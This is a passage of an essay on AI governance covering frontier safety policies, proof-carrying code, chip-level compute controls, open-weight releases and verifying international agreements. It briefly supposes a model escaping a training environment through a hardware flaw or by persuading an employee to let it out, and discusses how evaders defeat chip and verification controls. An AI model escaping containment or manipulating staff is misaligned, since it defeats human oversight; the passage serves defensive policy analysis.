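Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the most recent, took effect on 8 July. It relies on Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers it sees, its safeguards and its assessment of the remaining risk. It also contains procedures for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The evidence consists of tests, descriptions of safeguards and expert judgement. A proof could support a claim about one safeguard, such as a limit on who can copy a model's parameters, but not the whole assessment.

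Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and a sound proof might have helped decide whether work could continue. It dropped that promise in February 2026, so a missing or failed proof would now be one more fact for the reviewers to weigh.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. The framework draws on ISO 42001, among other standards, and applies to models OpenAI has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the new one. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and then judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It doesn't require the safeguards to come with a proof.

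In September 2026, OpenAI also issued a statement on safety cases for frontier training. A safety case for a training run has to convince reviewers before the model is finished, so it can't rely on tests of the finished model. Proofs about the training environment could help fill this gap. If engineers have verified the program that controls the environment's network connections, their result will still hold when the model gains an ability nobody predicted, unless the model finds a flaw in the hardware or persuades an employee to let it out.

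### The smallest changes that would help

The most useful change in Europe would be a clause in the draft standard on accuracy and robustness that lets a proof replace specified tests. The conditions could be like those in aviation, where developers must justify every assumption and still test the finished product. The lift's provider could then run 30,000 trips per sensor instead of 30 million trips with the whole system. The EU wouldn't have to amend the Act, because the provider would still test the system against a probabilistic threshold. If the first edition is too far advanced to change, the committee could add the clause to the second.

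In the United States, NIST could supplement its framework with guidance on when to rely on formal evidence. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards, so they would have to consider the guidance even though NIST can't compel anyone to follow it.

Auditors would also need a common format for proofs. Each file should contain the specification, the assumptions, the proof and a digital fingerprint of the exact software it covers. Auditors could then rerun the checker, confirm that the company is using that version, and spend most of their time reviewing the assumptions. The companies that signed the White House accord could adopt such a format without waiting for legislation.

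The companies could also agree on how to advertise proofs. A developer should name the property it has proved and the main assumptions, for instance that unapproved payments can't exceed £300 in any 30 days if the bank follows its instructions. If it has verified only its payment gate, it shouldn't call the whole assistant "provably safe". California regulators might not need a new law to act against the worst exaggerations, since SB 53 already forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

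## How could such rules be enforced?

Banks, app stores and cloud companies could enforce some design rules automatically by refusing any program without a valid proof. This would catch many careless developers, but it would not stop people who run a system on their own computers. Chips that could stop them are still years away.

Russell worries most about people who break the rules on purpose, as those who spread malware do. Novelists have dealt with this by imagining societies that ban intelligent machines, but he hopes a solution to malware would suggest something less drastic.

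The comparison with malware fits some rule-breakers better than others:

- The law can reach a careless developer, who will mostly comply if the rules are clear and the checks are routine.
- A deliberate evader knows the rules and hides, as malware authors do.
- A state outside an agreement makes its own laws, so other states can only watch it, persuade it or put pressure on it.

One person can write a computer virus on a laptop, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can therefore detect the training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out. But a finished model is easy to copy, so a stolen or published one is much harder to control.

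### Programs that carry their own proofs

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, set out five steps by which proof-carrying code lets a computer check a stranger's program:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of the computer's memory a program may read or change.
2. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy and attaches the proof.
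3. The recipient's computer works out, from the program itself, the exact statement that the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker tests whether the attached proof establishes that statement.
5. If it does, the computer runs the program. If it doesn't, the computer refuses.

The third step protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer match it. An altered program can pass only if it still obeys the policy.

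Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, which are small programs that choose which network messages an application receives. Their checker was about five pages of code and approved each filter in one to three milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times as fast as a standard kind of filter that the computer had to check at every step. But the longest filter had only 47 instructions, and Necula and Lee thought the main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

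Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a modern use in Linux, which lets people load small programs into its kernel if a built-in analyser finds them safe. One safe program writes u bytes into an 800-byte space and then writes at most 800 − u bytes after them. The analyser treats the two lengths as unrelated numbers between 0 and 800. It calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. The missing fact is simply

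u + (800 − u) = 800.

Two research projects let people attach a proof of such facts to a program, and Linux could then accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

Russell cites the machine-checkable standards for phone applications as a small-scale precedent. These checks can be a simple form of proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a policy. If the policy covers only type safety, which means that a program never confuses one kind of data with another, the proof can be reduced to a set of labels, as in Java, according to *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009). Phones also check digital signatures, but a signature shows who approved an application, not what it will do. People already accept these automatic checks on their software, but the checks establish much less than Russell wants to prove about AI.

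The bill-paying assistant described earlier would suit this method well. The vendor would send the bank its payment gate with a proof that the gate enforces the £300 limit, and the bank would refuse to connect the assistant if the proof failed. The bank should also run the gate on its own computers, because otherwise the vendor could submit one gate and use another.

Vendors may object that sending a proof with a program effectively reveals the code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes having the vendor run the checker in a protected environment that produces signed evidence of the result, so the bank learns that the proof is valid without seeing the proof or the code.

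### What the recipient still has to trust

A faulty checker can be worse than none, because people rely on it. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the roughly 5,000-line checker from one of the Linux projects. In some cases the checker accepted a proof step without checking it. They showed that an attacker could forge a certificate and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

Their replacement checker, Keel, comes with a proof of its own correctness and rejects the forged certificates. Its users must still trust the part of Linux that specifies what must be proved, the mathematical descriptions of the programming language and the kernel's functions, and the compiler. A checker can be smaller than the one they replaced. *QED at Large* (2020) mentions one for proof-carrying code that was designed to be as small as possible and came to under 2,700 lines.

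No checker can verify that the policy expresses what its writers intended. The procedure also works only if the recipient wants to run the check. A bank does, but an evader who owns the computer can delete the checker.

### Chips that refuse unapproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this by building the check into the chips that run AI. Their "provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that carry a proof of meeting the chip's rules, and the law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful chips to include the check. Besides the tamper detection described earlier, they suggest further controls:

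- A program could stop working after a set date, according to a secure clock in the chip.
- A chip could work only in permitted places.
- A chip could need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down a project by withholding them.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components don't exist yet. A more basic obstacle is that today's leading models are neural networks, and nobody can produce the required proofs about them, so a strict rule would ban them all.

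More recent proposals have chips check simpler conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an extra processor that could require an unexpired licence, limit the amount of training or allow a model to run only with particular safeguards. A licence shows that somebody approved the work, so its reliability depends on that person's judgement.

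Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI hardware by how close they are to use. His ratings come from published research rather than his own tests. They include these:

| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refuse or cut off a customer | Usable now |
| Inspectors visit data centres | Usable now |
| Servers locate a chip by timing its replies | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Chips count their own calculations | Needs research and development |
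| Chips stop working when a licence expires | Needs research and development |
| Several governments must approve a training run | Speculative |

None of the 20 is a chip that demands a proof of what a program will do.

Locating a chip is easier than most other chip-based controls because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server's coded question within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and answered from another device.

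Controls inside the chip will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the work began in January 2027, the controls would become effective between mid-2032 and early 2035.

### Objections to controlling chips

An evader who owns a chip can attack it with lasers, voltage changes or specialist tools. Ansari replies that protection doesn't have to be perfect, as long as breaking it costs companies and criminal groups more than complying and leaves evidence when a state does it. Even a state would struggle to modify thousands of chips one at a time. He is more worried that a state might insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in the production run.

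Chips already in use lack these controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests attaching separate devices to them that would record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Inspectors and cameras could also watch for tampering, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but inspectors would first have to know where the chips were. Old chips become more useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

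Monitoring could expose trade secrets and what people do with their computers. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and using technology that keeps the data confidential. This would protect ordinary users fairly well, but large companies would remain somewhat exposed because, according to Ansari, perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

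The hardest objection to answer is that whoever issues the tokens could shut down every system that depends on them, including a hospital's or a political opponent's. Countries that import their chips would give foreigners that power. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip would help, but nobody has built such a system or settled what happens when one government doesn't respond. It would be wiser to start with hardware that only reports violations and leave the response to courts and governments.

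### Openly released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall or repair the copies. Users can usually remove the built-in safeguards too, as Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* points out. Limits on large training runs won't prevent this, because adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it.

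How much this limits enforcement depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Ansari cites an assessment that Chinese models, many of them open, have become competitive within months of leading American releases. If that pattern continues, a rule that binds only closed models might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months. The delay would still be useful if people used it to repair the software that the ability threatened.

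Banning open releases altogether would remove what some people see as a protection against a few companies controlling AI. Keep The Future Human argues that this protection is doubtful, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. It calls for strong restrictions on releasing powerful systems, comparable to those on details of nuclear technology.

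Regulators can still control what a model can reach. A bank that accepts payments only through a verified gate is protected whichever model the customer uses, and a laboratory can refuse to make DNA that fails a safety check. But some harmful acts, such as writing convincing scams or attacking badly protected computers, need nobody's permission. The best defence against attacks on computers is to make the computers more secure, and AI-written proofs could help.

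### Checking what another state does

A state can't send its police into another state's data centres, so an agreement between them needs a way to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that each state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

Suppose a state declares that a data centre spent 60 days training a model. Inspectors can pick parts of the training record at random, run them again and compare the results. If 1% of the parts are false and the inspectors check 300 parts, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can also read the electricity meters. If the centre ran at full power for 90 days, the state has to explain what it was running for the other 30. These checks could still miss a hidden data centre, and researchers don't yet have reliable ways to detect false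 records designed to pass a repeat run.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical, using security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The three methods that rely on people, which include whistleblowing and interviews, could start soonest. If each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and they failed independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because a government could frighten its staff into silence, which would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Inspectors could also read the code running on the chips, which requires little new technology but exposes secrets that rival states want to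 protect.

In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals for controlling AI computing as still conceptual or in early negotiation. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but talks alone don't let either government check what the other is doing. A channel for reporting AI incidents could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, but each government would have to trust the other to report honestly.
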